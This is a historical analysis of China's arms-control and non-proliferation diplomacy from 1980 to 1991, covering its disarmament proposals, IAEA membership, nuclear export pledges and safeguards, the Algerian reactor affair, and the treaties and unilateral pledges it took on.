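In his opening speech Zhang had asked for a convention that banned the use, manufacture and stockpiling of chemical weapons, required states to destroy existing stocks, and included international inspection. He wanted the committee to start drafting at once instead of waiting for the superpowers to agree on a text and hand it over, a practice he called well out of date. The delegation submitted a working paper on the main contents of a convention in June 1980 and a fuller set of proposals in March 1984, the year the CD began serious negotiations.

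China insisted that the new chemical weapons convention ban use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which China recognised, already prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war, and some delegations thought that a second ban might weaken the first. But the protocol let states make and stockpile the weapons, and many governments had joined it while reserving the right to retaliate in kind. The 1993 convention does ban use. Many other states also wanted the ban, so its inclusion is weak evidence of China's influence.

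Inspection was harder for China. Zhang could endorse it in 1980 because nobody had yet made a specific proposal. In 1984 the United States presented a draft that would have let inspectors into a wide range of sites at short notice, and in 1987 the Soviet Union, which had long resisted such visits, accepted them in principle. If China signed, foreign inspectors might now visit its chemical plants or military bases. According to Lewis, China proposed limits on how intrusive the inspections could be, and did the same later in the test ban talks, where it feared that other states would use inspections to spy.

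Negotiating over chemical weapons suited China because the superpowers had tens of thousands of tonnes each and would have to do most of the destroying. Still, China spent years helping to write a treaty that would restrict its own forces and open its factories to inspection, which is more than it did on any nuclear question in this period. The treaty was unfinished at the end of 1989, so China had no obligations under it.

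### Weapons in space and guarantees for non-nuclear states

In March 1985 the CD set up a committee on preventing an arms race in outer space, and China submitted a paper on its basic position the same month. China proposed banning weapons in space first and dealing with military satellites later.

The order made sense for China. It had no weapons in space but had been launching photographic satellites since 1975. In 1983 President Reagan announced that the United States would try to build a defence against ballistic missiles, partly with weapons in orbit. Such a defence might never have stopped thousands of Soviet warheads, but China had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States. A ban on space weapons would have protected them without restricting any Chinese programme known from those years. The United States refused to negotiate one, and the committee only discussed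 the issues.

*China enters the arms-control arena*, an article in the American journal *Arms Control Today*, describes Chinese participation in UN disarmament meetings as more frequent and more constructive from the early 1980s. It attributes this partly to China's wish to have its interests considered when the superpowers negotiated over missile defence and intermediate-range missiles.

China was also comfortable discussing guarantees to non-nuclear states. By 1980 each of the five nuclear powers had made some promise not to use nuclear weapons against such states, but only China's was unconditional. The American and British promises, for example, made an exception for a state that attacked them alongside a nuclear-armed ally. Zhang offered to work on a convention to replace the five promises. A strong convention would have required the other four powers to move towards China's position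 without China having to change its own. The committee never produced one.

### The 1982 proposal

The UN General Assembly held its second special session on disarmament in June and July 1982. The US Central Intelligence Agency's *China at the UN*, dated 8 June 1982, judged that Chinese views had changed little since the mid-1960s and that there was no evidence of a well-developed Chinese approach to arms control. It predicted that China would probably support other countries' proposals rather than lead on any itself.

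Three days later Foreign Minister Huang Hua presented a Chinese plan. *Von Maximalforderungen zum Gradualismus* ("From maximal demands to gradualism"), a German analysis from the same month, describes it (Weggel, 1982). China called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, improving and making nuclear weapons, and to cut their existing stocks of every type by 50 per cent. If they did, China was ready to join the other nuclear powers in ending the development and production of nuclear weapons and destroying those that remained.

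Huang proposed the halving as one of four measures in a programme that also had six principles. The principles included strict verification, an equal say for all states, and parallel cuts in nuclear and conventional forces. The other three measures were promises about the use of nuclear weapons, a promise by every state not to use conventional force against others, and a ban on chemical and biological weapons. China followed up with a letter on 21 June, one of dozens of submissions in the United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee of the Twelfth Special Session* (1982).

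Huang's offer was more usable than China's 1974 demands about foreign troops and bases. Zhang's 1980 formula addressed the arsenals but did not specify how small the gap had to become. Huang gave a figure and said what China would do once the superpowers reached it.

Weggel links the figure to a change in Chinese thinking. Under Mao, Chinese writers had treated the arms race as a product of the superpowers' own political and economic systems, which left little for negotiators to do. By 1982 they were paying more attention to the momentum of military technology and the effects of arms talks, and were carefully counting other countries' weapons. They had also dropped Mao's line that the atomic bomb was a paper tiger, and the *People's Daily* was telling readers that a single 20-megaton bomb could wipe out New York.

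India offered a competing plan at the same session. Its draft resolution, also in the United Nations report, asked all nuclear powers to simultaneously freeze production of nuclear weapons and the material for making them. China would have had to stop at once with a few hundred warheads at most, while the United States and the Soviet Union kept more than 20,000 each. Zhang had rejected a production halt on these grounds two years before. Under Huang's plan, China could keep producing weapons until the superpowers had stopped and had halved their stocks.

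### How the conditions changed

In September 1983 Huang's successor, Wu Xueqian, eased the terms a little. The superpowers still had to take practical steps to stop testing, improving and making nuclear weapons, but they now only had to agree to halve their arsenals before all the nuclear powers met at a conference to negotiate further cuts.

The 50 per cent figure then lost its importance. In the autumn of 1985 the Chinese speaker in the General Assembly's general debate called on the two powers to reduce their arsenals "drastically", and said they could still destroy each other after cutting them by half, let alone by a quarter. *Committee debate towards fewer weapons hope*, an undated account, records a Chinese delegate making much the same point, that the two countries could still destroy the world several times over after a 50 per cent cut. In November 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev met in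 Geneva and endorsed the principle of 50 per cent reductions.

Premier Zhao Ziyang gave the revised terms in a speech in March 1986. The table compares them with the earlier versions.

| Date | What the superpowers had to do first | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| November 1971 | Promise not to use nuclear weapons first; close nuclear bases abroad and bring home the forces and weapons there | A world conference on banning nuclear weapons |
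| February 1980 | Cut their arsenals until the gap with the other nuclear powers is minimal | The other nuclear powers join in reducing and destroying the weapons |
| June 1982 | Stop testing, improving and making nuclear weapons; cut their stocks by half | China and the others stop developing and making them, and destroy what is left |
| September 1983 | Take practical steps to stop; agree to cut by half | A conference of all nuclear powers on further cuts |
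| March 1986 | Stop testing, making and deploying; drastically reduce and destroy weapons deployed at home and abroad | A broad international conference including all nuclear powers |

The words "at home and abroad" were probably aimed at Soviet intermediate-range missiles in Asia, which could reach Chinese cities. Washington and Moscow were discussing the removal of such missiles from Europe, and China did not want the Soviet Union to keep or add to those in Asia. The treaty that Washington and Moscow signed in December 1987 eliminated these missiles everywhere, as China wanted. However, it covered less than 5 per cent of the two countries' warheads, which was far short of either version of the Chinese terms.

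### Whether the superpowers could have met China's terms

Critics suspected that Beijing had chosen terms the superpowers would never meet. The CIA analysts did not quite say this, but they argued that staying out of arms talks let China criticise the superpowers' arsenals while developing its own, which would be a motive for setting such terms. They also noted that Moscow wanted any limits on nuclear weapons to take account of British, French and Chinese forces. Beijing could answer that demand by pointing to its prior conditions. Weggel is more sympathetic to China, but he too observes that it addressed its appeal only to others while modernising its own forces.

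Beijing could reasonably reply that equal percentage cuts would have very unequal effects. If every nuclear power had halved its arsenal in 1982, the superpowers would each have kept more than 10,000 warheads and lost little of their ability to destroy one another. China might have been left with too few to be sure that any would survive a surprise attack. Britain and France also refused to put their forces into negotiations until the superpowers had greatly reduced their arsenals, and they did not name a figure either.

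The 1982 terms were demanding, but later events suggest that they were not impossible to meet. By the mid-1990s the United States had cut its stockpile to about half its 1982 size and had stopped testing and producing new warheads. Russia had not tested since 1990 and was dismantling weapons in large numbers. A Chinese government still committed to Huang's figure would have faced awkward questions about when it would accept limits itself.

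China had avoided them by giving up the 50 per cent figure ten years earlier. It had a fair case for the change, since half of 23,000 warheads could still destroy China many times over. But this was just as true in June 1982, when Huang chose 50 per cent. By late 1985, the superpowers were discussing the same number. The new wording required a "drastic" reduction, which let China decide for itself when the condition was met.

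The United States and Russia have since cut their stockpiles by more than four fifths from the 1982 level, and China has not joined in. Shen, in *Remarks by China H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian*, still called on the countries with the largest arsenals to make "drastic and substantive reductions" to create the conditions for others to take part. Both countries have several times as many warheads as China, so the principle that the largest should go first still applies. But China still uses this formula after cuts much deeper than the ones Huang asked for, and the formula has never required it to give up any warheads.

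## Joining the International Atomic Energy Agency, 1983–1991

The Conference on Disarmament gave China a platform and, through the consensus rule, a veto. The IAEA offered less of both, since its members decide most questions by majority vote and its work does not cover the superpowers' arsenals. China joined in January 1984 mainly because it wanted to buy nuclear reactors. The United States, its preferred supplier, asked in return for promises about China's own nuclear exports. Keeping those promises would require China to give up more than any commitment it had yet accepted in New York or Geneva.

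### Why China waited until 1984

In September 1971 the agency's General Conference, the yearly meeting of all its members, elected "China" to the Board of Governors for two years, according to the IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (1971). The government on Taiwan still represented China in the agency. In December, after Beijing had won the Chinese seat at the United Nations, the board decided that only Beijing could represent China in the agency as well. The decision excluded Taiwan, but Beijing did not join the agency at that point.

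The decision left the agency in an awkward position because it still had to inspect nuclear material in Taiwan. The Wilson Center lists diplomatic documents from 1972 about these inspections. The agency prepared one for May or June of that year, and another at the request of Canada, which was supplying Taiwan with a research reactor. In November the Canadian embassy in Beijing raised the need for further inspections with the Chinese Foreign Ministry. Although Beijing had reason to dislike a UN-linked agency dealing with Taiwan at all, it also had reason to want the reactor monitored.

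A simpler explanation for the delay is that China had little use for the agency. Almost all of China's nuclear work was military until 1978, according to *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002), a study of American and Chinese diplomacy on the spread of weapons. An agency that promotes civil nuclear energy offers little to a country with no power reactors and no plans to import any. The IAEA also ran the inspections for the NPT, which Beijing was still denouncing.

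Economic reform changed this. Deng Xiaoping, who led China from the late 1970s, wanted to quadruple national output in twenty years, but energy shortages were already leaving factories idle. Officials planned to build nuclear plants with 10,000 megawatts of capacity by 2000, but China could not design or manufacture them alone. They also had to find work for a nuclear industry of 100,000 to 150,000 people, which the government had told to shift from about 80 per cent military work to about 80 per cent civilian.

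China applied for membership in 1983, and the General Conference approved it that October. The IAEA dates China's membership from 1 January 1984. Beijing joined as a new member rather than taking up the place the Board of Governors had assigned it in 1971, which fits its position that nothing Taiwan had signed was binding on China. China also gained a seat on the board in 1984. The board approves safeguards agreements and judges whether a state has broken one, so China had a vote on other countries' inspections.

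### Reactors for promises

American firms could not legally sell reactors to China until the two governments had concluded a nuclear cooperation agreement. Talks began in the autumn of 1981. Westinghouse and General Electric were eager to sell because the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had left them with poor prospects of building more reactors at home. China, which hoped to learn to build its own reactors, also had French, West German, Japanese and Soviet bidders. But most reactor designs outside the Soviet Union derived from American ones, and American firms had experience of handing over complete plans.

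The talks stalled in 1982 over China's nuclear exports. In the early 1980s Chinese firms supplied Argentina, Brazil, India and South Africa with uranium, heavy water (which some types of reactor need) or both, without asking for safeguards. All four countries had nuclear weapons programmes or were keeping the option open. Washington wanted China to require safeguards on its exports, and China refused.

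Medeiros thinks most of these sales were about money, and the list of customers supports him. It included India, a rival that China had fought in 1962, and South Africa, even though Ambassador Yu Peiwen had declared in August 1981 that China was "emphatically opposed" to its producing nuclear weapons. Many contracts went through commercial middlemen, some of whom may not have told the Chinese where the goods would end up. If so, those sales were careless rather than part of a deliberate policy of spreading the bomb.

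In February 1983 the US secretary of state, George Shultz, told American businessmen in Beijing that there would be no agreement unless China changed its policies. When one asked why Westinghouse could not have a licence, Shultz accused him of dismissing the problem of proliferation. Shultz also invited a Chinese team to Washington. The two sides held five rounds of talks between July 1983 and April 1984, and the Americans repeated their condition in each.

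China announced its application to the IAEA in the same summer. When the agency accepted it in October, Chinese officials gave three undertakings about nuclear exports:

- they would be for peaceful purposes only;
- they would all be under IAEA safeguards;
- the buyer could not pass them to a third country without China's consent.

China had refused the safeguards condition only a year before. The timing suggests that the application and the undertakings were among the concessions China was willing to make to get reactors. China also had a political motive. In August 1982 Beijing and Washington had eased a serious dispute over American arms sales to Taiwan, and an agreement on something as sensitive as nuclear technology would show that relations had recovered. Chinese leaders hoped such an agreement would also lead the United States to relax its controls on other advanced exports.

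### What Zhao and Li promised

In a toast at a White House dinner on 10 January 1984, Premier Zhao Ziyang called the NPT discriminatory but said that China did not advocate, encourage or engage in nuclear proliferation, "nor do we help other countries develop nuclear weapons". The *People's Daily* printed the pledge.

Medeiros treats the toast as the first time a senior Chinese official accepted the principle of non-proliferation, but the first part of the formula was older. Zhang Wenjin had told the Geneva committee in 1980 that China did not encourage the spread of nuclear weapons, Yu had said much the same in 1981, and Vice Premier Li Peng had repeated it in October 1983. Zhao added a statement about China's own conduct, which other governments could check against its actions. He also spoke as head of government. But he used the present tense, so the Americans asked whether the promise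 covered the future. Chinese officials told them privately that China had given up the Maoist position for good.

That was enough for the Reagan administration to finish the text, and the two governments initialled it during Reagan's visit to Beijing in April 1984. Within two months, American newspapers reported that China had helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme and Chinese scientists had recently visited one of the programme's main plants.

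The administration can't have been very surprised. In June 1983, a month before the talks resumed, the State Department's intelligence bureau had concluded in a secret paper that China had given such help. The visit was a new problem because it appeared to come after Zhao's toast. Chinese diplomats replied that the scientists had gone only to gather information, under a long-standing exchange. Privately, they said that low-level officials had made the visit and would not do it again. The first reply may have been partly true, since Chinese engineers had things to learn from Pakistan's plant, but it did not settle whether China considered such exchanges a form of help.

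Pakistan was China's closest ally and India's enemy, and China had strong reasons to want it to be able to stand up to India without Chinese troops. This mattered more to China than any reactor contract. The Reagan administration nevertheless suspended the agreement and asked for clearer promises, and Chinese leaders gave several over the next year.

| Date | Who made the promise, and where | What it added |
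|---|---|---|
| October 1983 | Chinese officials, on China's admission to the IAEA | Exports peaceful, under safeguards, and not passed on without consent |
| January 1984 | Zhao Ziyang, at the White House | China does not help others develop nuclear weapons |
| Later in 1984 | Zhao, to the National People's Congress in Beijing | The same promise, made publicly at home |
| September 1984 | Jiang Xinxiong, head of the nuclear industry ministry, at the IAEA | China's nuclear imports also for peaceful use only |
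| January 1985 | Li Peng, to the Chinese news agency Xinhua | The promise holds "either at the present or in the future" |

Repeating the promise was somewhat useful, because a promise to China's own legislature is harder to disown than a dinner toast, and Li's wording closed the gap Zhao had left. But none of the promises mentioned Pakistan, and nobody defined "help". A government could believe it was keeping every promise in the table while its scientists visited a foreign plant, as long as it did not regard the visit as assistance.

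China did change the terms of some of its nuclear trade. In late 1984 and early 1985 it signed nuclear cooperation agreements with Brazil and Argentina, which had both earlier bought unsafeguarded material from it. The agreements required IAEA safeguards on everything supplied and prohibited retransfer without China's consent. They are better evidence of a new policy than any of the speeches, because the other party could hold China to a signed text and China risked losing business by insisting on these terms.

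### The unsigned summary and Congress's conditions

Several senators wrote to Shultz in December 1984 to complain that China's assurances were vague. The next year Richard Kennedy, the American ambassador for non-proliferation, took a document called "Summary of Discussions" to Beijing. It set out how Washington understood China's promises, and reportedly stated that China would not assist Pakistan's weapons programme in any way. Chinese officials would not sign it. Kennedy said they accepted its content orally, which China never publicly confirmed or denied.

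Both sides could accept the arrangement. The administration could tell Congress that it had a specific assurance, and China had not put its name to a statement about an ally. But if the two governments later disagreed about what China had promised, the only written record would be American. That year *The New Republic*, an American magazine, objected that Kennedy was relying on unwritten and unofficial assurances.

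The two governments signed the nuclear cooperation agreement in July 1985, and Reagan sent it to Congress on 24 July. His officials defended it at hearings that autumn. Paul Wolfowitz, an assistant secretary of state, insisted that the Chinese statements were high-level policy and not "mere toasts tossed off in haste". James Lilley, a State Department official and later ambassador to China, testified that he had seen no evidence that China had broken its word. In October, during the hearings, the *Washington Post* revealed that China had signed a nuclear cooperation protocol with Iran in June. The protocol covered civil projects under safeguards, so it broke no promise, but it did not help the administration's case.

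Congress approved the agreement in December 1985 with conditions. Before any American firm could export a reactor, the president had to certify to Congress that China's conduct on proliferation was acceptable. Reagan was not willing to certify this, and no president did until 1998.

China had therefore joined the IAEA and changed its declared export policy without getting the American reactors. In 1986 it bought its first large power reactors from France instead. It did not withdraw its pledges or leave the agency, although either would have been easy. The hope of buying American reactors can explain why China made the promises when it did, but hardly why it kept repeating them after 1985. By then it had other suppliers to reassure, and breaking public promises would have been embarrassing. The American government, which was working with both China and Pakistan against the Soviet army in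 Afghanistan, also put less pressure on China. Medeiros describes non-proliferation as a minor issue between Washington and Beijing for the rest of the decade.

### The voluntary-offer agreement

On 24 September 1985, while Congress was still considering the agreement, the Chinese delegate Zhou Ping told the IAEA's General Conference that China would open some of its civilian nuclear plants to inspection. He did not name the plants. The announcement surprised the other delegates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. China was then the only one of the five nuclear powers that had not put any civilian plant under safeguards. Inspectors had made their first visit to a Soviet plant the month before.

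China and the agency negotiated the details for three years and signed a safeguards agreement on 20 September 1988. It entered into force on 18 September 1989. Diplomats call this kind of agreement a voluntary offer, because neither IAEA membership nor the NPT obliges a nuclear-weapon state to make one. The text, in the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), consists largely of standard rules for nuclear accounting.

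1. China gives the agency a list of peaceful facilities that it is willing to open. It may add facilities or remove them whenever it sees fit.
2. The agency selects the facilities on the list where it wants to apply safeguards. A selection takes effect as soon as China receives notice of it.
3. China reports all the nuclear material in a selected facility within thirty days of the end of the month in which the agency chose it. After that it reports changes in the stock on a similar schedule.
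4. Inspectors check the accounts and make their own measurements. China must consent to each inspector, and may ask them to study especially sensitive design information on Chinese soil instead of sending it to Vienna.
5. China may withdraw material from a selected facility by notifying the agency of the date, the quantity and the composition. It must do so in advance except in exceptional circumstances, but it does not have to give a reason. Safeguards on the material then end. China may take a whole facility off the list in much the same way.
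6. Either side may end the agreement on six months' notice if, after consulting the other, it considers that the agreement no longer serves its purpose.

The agency can choose freely at the second step, but only from a list that China wrote. China's right of withdrawal at the fifth step matters even more. Inspectors can discover if China removes material from a selected facility without giving notice, but once China gives notice, it may use the material for any purpose, including weapons.

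The two parties acknowledged in the preamble that the agreement "necessarily" had a different purpose from those with non-nuclear states. Iran's agreement under the NPT is a standard example of an agreement with a non-nuclear state, and the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974) gives its terms.

| | China, 1988 | Iran, 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| What is open to inspection | Facilities that China lists and the agency selects | All nuclear material in all peaceful activities |
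| What inspectors look for | Material leaving a selected facility without notice | Material going into nuclear weapons |
| Taking material out of safeguards | China's right, on notice | Only in narrow cases set out in the agreement |
| Way out | Six months' notice | Leaving the NPT |

The other nuclear powers had similar arrangements, though they differed in breadth. The American offer covered every facility except those of direct importance to national security, while China promised only "some" of its civilian ones. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has since dropped the word "some" and writes that China voluntarily placed "its civilian nuclear facilities" under safeguards.

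A nuclear power's voluntary offer to accept inspections is useful even though it cannot stop that country from making weapons, because it shares some of the burden of inspection. Non-nuclear states had complained that only their industries bore the expense and risked having commercial secrets exposed. In a United Nations debate in 1989, a speaker for the European Community's twelve members called the agreement with China one of the outstanding events of the previous year, because it meant that all five recognized nuclear powers had made such agreements.

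The 1988 agreement also had a practical use for China, because it made buying from abroad easier. Many governments will sell nuclear equipment or fuel only if the buyer accepts safeguards. Under Article 22 of the agreement, China can ask the agency to meet such a requirement by inspecting either the imported material or an equivalent amount of China's own. In return, China had to set up a national system, to international standards, to account for the material in the selected facilities. It would have needed such a system anyway to run a civil nuclear industry well.

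On every count, the agreement was a low-commitment step.

### Why the pledges outran control

The export pledges were the only commitments China made between 1983 and 1989 that could cost it money. If China insisted on safeguards, it would lose any customer that refused them, and those customers had been a large part of its early trade. The government made the pledges before it had any reliable way to enforce them.

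When China joined the IAEA, it put the Ministry of Nuclear Industry in charge of relations with the agency and of decisions on nuclear trade. The ministry ran its own mission in Vienna, separate from the Foreign Ministry's, and in the mid-1980s it did not consult the Foreign Ministry on its contracts with other countries. So Chinese diplomats were answering American questions about sales they might not have known about, and officials in the industry that wanted to export also decided which exports were acceptable. Jiang Xinxiong, who told the agency in 1984 that China would be a responsible supplier, headed the Ministry of Nuclear Industry.

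The Foreign Ministry was poorly equipped to take over. It had created a disarmament division only in 1982, and nobody there specialised in nuclear non-proliferation. None of its disarmament experts took part in the talks with the Americans. China instead sent people from the nuclear industry and the state science commission, who knew reactors well but had less reason to consider how a promise to the United States would apply to a contract in a third country.

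The exporting firms negotiated most sales themselves, and in the early 1980s the government set almost no conditions. The firms badly needed foreign currency because the state was cutting the nuclear industry's budget while telling it to find civilian work. Selling uranium or heavy water abroad brought in money at once, whereas converting a weapons plant to civilian production would take years.

According to Medeiros, China sold India between 130 and 250 tonnes of heavy water without safeguards from 1982 to 1987. The later deliveries would have come well after China had promised safeguards on all its exports. They may have fulfilled earlier contracts, or a firm or middleman may have ignored the policy. Either explanation is more likely than Beijing deciding to strengthen India's nuclear programme.

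China's help to Pakistan, by contrast, dated from the 1970s and served Chinese foreign policy, so better export controls would not necessarily have ended it. Medeiros finds that it continued in the second half of the 1980s, though on a smaller scale and with less effect. China has never admitted to it, and in 1995 its State Council Information Office maintained that China had never exported sensitive technologies such as those for uranium enrichment. American government reports from the same decade concluded that China had given Pakistan's weapons programme substantial help before 1992. Most of the public evidence comes from American intelligence, but it is detailed and consistent with hints by Pakistan's former leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto about a secret agreement with China in 1976.

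### The Algerian reactor

In early 1991 American analysts noticed from satellite pictures that China had been building a nuclear reactor in the Algerian desert for about three years. China and Algeria described it as a small research reactor of 10 to 15 megawatts, but its cooling towers looked too big for that, and it stood far from any town. The IAEA did not know about the reactor and had no arrangement to inspect it.

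The discovery came while Congress was debating whether to keep giving Chinese goods normal access to the American market, less than two years after the Chinese army had killed protesters around Tiananmen Square. Senator Joseph Biden said that China was becoming a "rogue elephant" among nations, and wanted to tie its trade status to its conduct on proliferation. The discovery also raised the question of how many other deals American officials had missed.

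China at first denied the reports. On 30 April 1991 the Foreign Ministry issued a detailed defence, which was unusual for it at the time. It said that China had signed its nuclear cooperation agreement with Algeria in February 1983, before joining the IAEA, so the question of safeguards had not arisen. China had instead obtained Algeria's promise to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The ministry added that a research reactor of this size could not be used to make nuclear weapons.

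It made no difference whether China was an IAEA member when it signed the agreement with Algeria, because the IAEA does not require its members to put their exports under safeguards. China's obligation was political, not legal, and came from its own undertaking in October 1983 that all its nuclear exports would be under safeguards. China gave that undertaking eight months after the agreement with Algeria but about four years before construction began. Whether China broke it depends on whether it covered everything China shipped from then on or only new contracts. China never specified which, and nobody seems to have pressed it to do so during the long negotiations over what its promises meant.

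China's dealings with Iran lend some support to the narrower interpretation. In November 1991 the Foreign Ministry acknowledged two contracts with Iran for small research equipment, signed in 1989 and 1991, and said that China had asked the IAEA to apply safeguards before shipment. The American government accepted that the reactors China supplied to Iran in this period were under safeguards. So China seems to have required safeguards in contracts signed after 1983 and to have treated the Algerian contract as exempt. This does not excuse China for failing to inform the IAEA, and it could have asked Algeria to accept inspection at any point during construction. The Iranian case also shows that China's first denials were unreliable, because in July 1991 a spokesman at its Washington embassy had said there were no nuclear deals with Iran.

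The charge of secrecy turned out to be partly wrong. In November 1991 American newspapers reported that Chinese officials had given a copy of the Algerian contract in late 1988 to Richard Kennedy, the official who had obtained China's oral agreement to the "Summary of Discussions". His office had not had the contract translated or told the rest of the government about it until early 1991. China had therefore shown the contract to the American government, though not to the IAEA, and at least one American official could have raised the matter more than two years earlier.

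By the time this came out, the dispute was over. Lilley, now ambassador in Beijing, had raised it with the Chinese several times, and two senior State Department officials had done the same in May and June. The French foreign minister had raised it in April, but European governments and firms, which hoped to sell China reactors, would not make their business conditional on it. The Foreign Ministry said in its statement of 30 April that Algeria would discuss safeguards with the IAEA. Two days later the Algerian ambassador in Washington announced that his country would accept inspection once the reactor was finished. Algeria and the IAEA concluded a safeguards agreement for the reactor in 1992.

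China lost very little by this, since it kept the contract and the inspectors would go to Algeria, not China. Chinese officials still resented the episode. They believed that Western governments treated any Chinese nuclear sale as a military one, and some in the industry suspected the Americans of using non-proliferation to keep a competitor out of the market.

The affair may also have hastened China's adoption, in the early 1990s, of internal rules that gave the Foreign Ministry a part, alongside the nuclear industry, in reviewing contracts for major nuclear exports. The government issued its first public regulations on nuclear exports in September 1997, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, almost fourteen years after China's first promise on the subject. The regulations required a licence for every sale, allowed only designated firms to trade, and prohibited help to any facility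 outside IAEA safeguards.

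## Treaties and pledges that cost little, 1981–1991

China joined seven treaties between 1981 and 1991. It could comply with most of them without changing anything it was doing, whereas its nuclear export pledges from the same decade required it to turn away customers. China also took two measures on its own. In 1985 it decided to cut its armed forces by a million troops, and in 1986 it promised to hold no more nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

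### The seven treaties

| Treaty | When China joined | What it forbids | Was China doing or planning this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Signed September 1981, ratified 7 April 1982 | Weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect; using mines, booby traps or incendiary weapons against civilians | It used mines, but could go on using them against military targets |
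| Antarctic Treaty | 8 June 1983 | Military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions in Antarctica | No; it had no station there until 1985 |
| Outer Space Treaty | 30 December 1983 | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon; military bases and weapons tests on the Moon | No known plan |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 15 November 1984 | Developing, making, stockpiling or transferring biological weapons | Disputed |
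| South Pacific nuclear-free zone, protocols 2 and 3 | Signed February 1987, ratified October 1988 | Using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members; testing nuclear devices in the zone | No; it tested only in Xinjiang, in its far west |
| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material | 10 January 1989 | Sending civil nuclear material abroad without guarding it to agreed standards | It traded in such material, and now had to guard it to those standards |
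| Seabed Treaty | 28 February 1991 | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction on the seabed more than 12 nautical miles from the coast | No known plan |

The exact dates come from the UN Regional Centre for Peace and Disarmament. They match the months given by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, except that the ministry lists the convention on nuclear material under February 1989. That convention takes effect for a new party thirty days after it deposits its papers, which probably explains the difference.

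Other governments had finished five of the seven texts before China took its seat in Geneva in 1980, and China accepted those five as they stood. The American and Soviet co-chairs of the old Geneva committee had drafted one of them, the Seabed Treaty, between themselves, as they had the NPT.

Most countries, like China, gave up little by joining the treaties. The superpowers had agreed to keep nuclear weapons off the seabed partly because neither had much use for them there. The Seabed Treaty does not restrict submarines, which could carry missiles and move. The Outer Space Treaty likewise allows ballistic missiles, which only pass through space, and conventional weapons in orbit.

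The South Pacific protocols resembled the Latin American one that China had joined in the 1970s. They mattered most to France, which was testing nuclear weapons in French Polynesia. The Soviet Union ratified them in 1988, a few months before China, while the United States, Britain and France did not sign until 1996. China's only weapons test in the region was an unarmed long-range missile that it fired into the ocean in May 1980. The protocols do not cover missile flights without a nuclear explosion.

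The Antarctic Treaty was unusual because it gave foreigners a right to inspect Chinese premises. Any party with a vote at the treaty's meetings may send observers to any station in Antarctica at any time. China opened its first station in February 1985 and gained a vote that October. Accepting inspection was a small concession, because China had chosen to build the station and received a say in how the continent was run.

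China had the most to reconsider under the convention on conventional weapons, because both it and Vietnam laid mines along their frontier after the 1979 war. The convention required China to aim its mines at military targets and to record where it put planned minefields, but did not limit how many mines it could keep. When China signed, it complained that the convention did not provide for verification and did too little to restrict an aggressor's use of mines on its victim's territory.

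### The promise about atmospheric tests

Premier Zhao Ziyang announced the test pledge on 21 March 1986, at a rally in Beijing for the United Nations' International Year of Peace. He said that China had not tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere for many years and would not do so in future, according to the text in the Joint Publications Research Service's *Worldwide Report* (1986), an American government collection of foreign press material. China's last atmospheric test was on 16 October 1980 (Benton, *China Conducts Atmospheric Nuclear Test*, 2023), almost five and a half years before the pledge.

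China continued to test underground. The *China Nuclear Chronology* (2011), compiled by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in the United States, records two underground tests in late 1984, another on 5 June 1987 and another on 29 September 1988. The last was reportedly of a neutron bomb, a weapon that releases more of its energy as radiation. Twelve days after Zhao's speech, the weapons scientists asked the party leadership for more tests. The pledge did not prevent them, because the work the scientists wanted to finish could be done underground.

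China gave up a little with Zhao's promise. In 1966 it had fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory, the most complete test possible of the whole weapon, and it could no longer repeat that without breaking the promise. It also lost the easiest way to test weapons of several megatons. But by 1986 China had managed without atmospheric tests for years, and they had become a political liability.

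Some of the pressure was domestic. On 22 December 1985, several hundred students from Xinjiang, most of them Turkic-speaking Muslims, marched in Beijing against the atmospheric tests of the previous twenty years. The James Martin Center describes this as apparently the first public anti-nuclear protest in China. The Foreign Ministry replied the next day that China needed a small number of tests for its security and that the great mass of the people supported them. Three months later, Zhao renounced atmospheric tests but not all nuclear testing. The protest may have influenced him, but the diplomatic motive is clearer. The Soviet Union was winning praise for its moratorium on all testing, and China had offered in February to join a test ban committee in Geneva.

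Zhao's promise covered most of what the Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits, but China did not join the treaty. The treaty bans even underground tests if their radioactive debris drifts across a border, and it requires members to give three months' notice before leaving. Zhao's promise had neither condition. Signing would also have embarrassed China, which had campaigned against the treaty for more than twenty years.

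The promise may nevertheless have had some legal force. France had also refused to join the treaty, and in 1974 its leaders announced that they would move their tests underground. Australia and New Zealand had taken France to the International Court of Justice, which ruled that these statements bound France because it had made them in public and intended to be bound. One could argue the same about Zhao's words, but it would have been hard to bring a case because China did not accept the court's jurisdiction. China has kept the promise.

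### A million soldiers

Hu Yaobang, the Communist Party leader, disclosed the troop cut on a visit to New Zealand on 19 April 1985. Some diplomats thought China wanted to ease tension with Vietnam and reassure the Soviet Union. Deng Xiaoping soon told the Burmese leader Ne Win that the cut was meant to save money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Troop Cut to Save Money, Deng Says*.

Deng had long wanted to save money. In a 1980 speech, he called for lower military spending and for fewer non-combatants and headquarters staff, an excess he described as "bloatedness". By 1984 he was telling commanders that the army should subordinate everything it did to developing the country by 2000.

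Deng explained the decision to the party's Military Commission on 4 June 1985. In *Speech At An Enlarged Meeting of the Military Commission*, Deng (1985) said the cut showed that China would take concrete action for peace, but he also argued that a smaller army would fight better. Overstaffed units would be hard to disperse in wartime and harder still to command. He said the reduction would be "all the more necessary" if the world situation got worse, which suggests that he did not see it as a concession to rivals.

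Deng thought the cut was safe because he no longer expected war soon. China had once believed that a world war was inevitable and imminent, and had hidden factories in mountains and caves. He now judged that only the superpowers could start such a war and that neither dared. China could therefore put its economy first. He told the officers to be patient for a few years, after which a richer country could spend more on better weapons and equipment.

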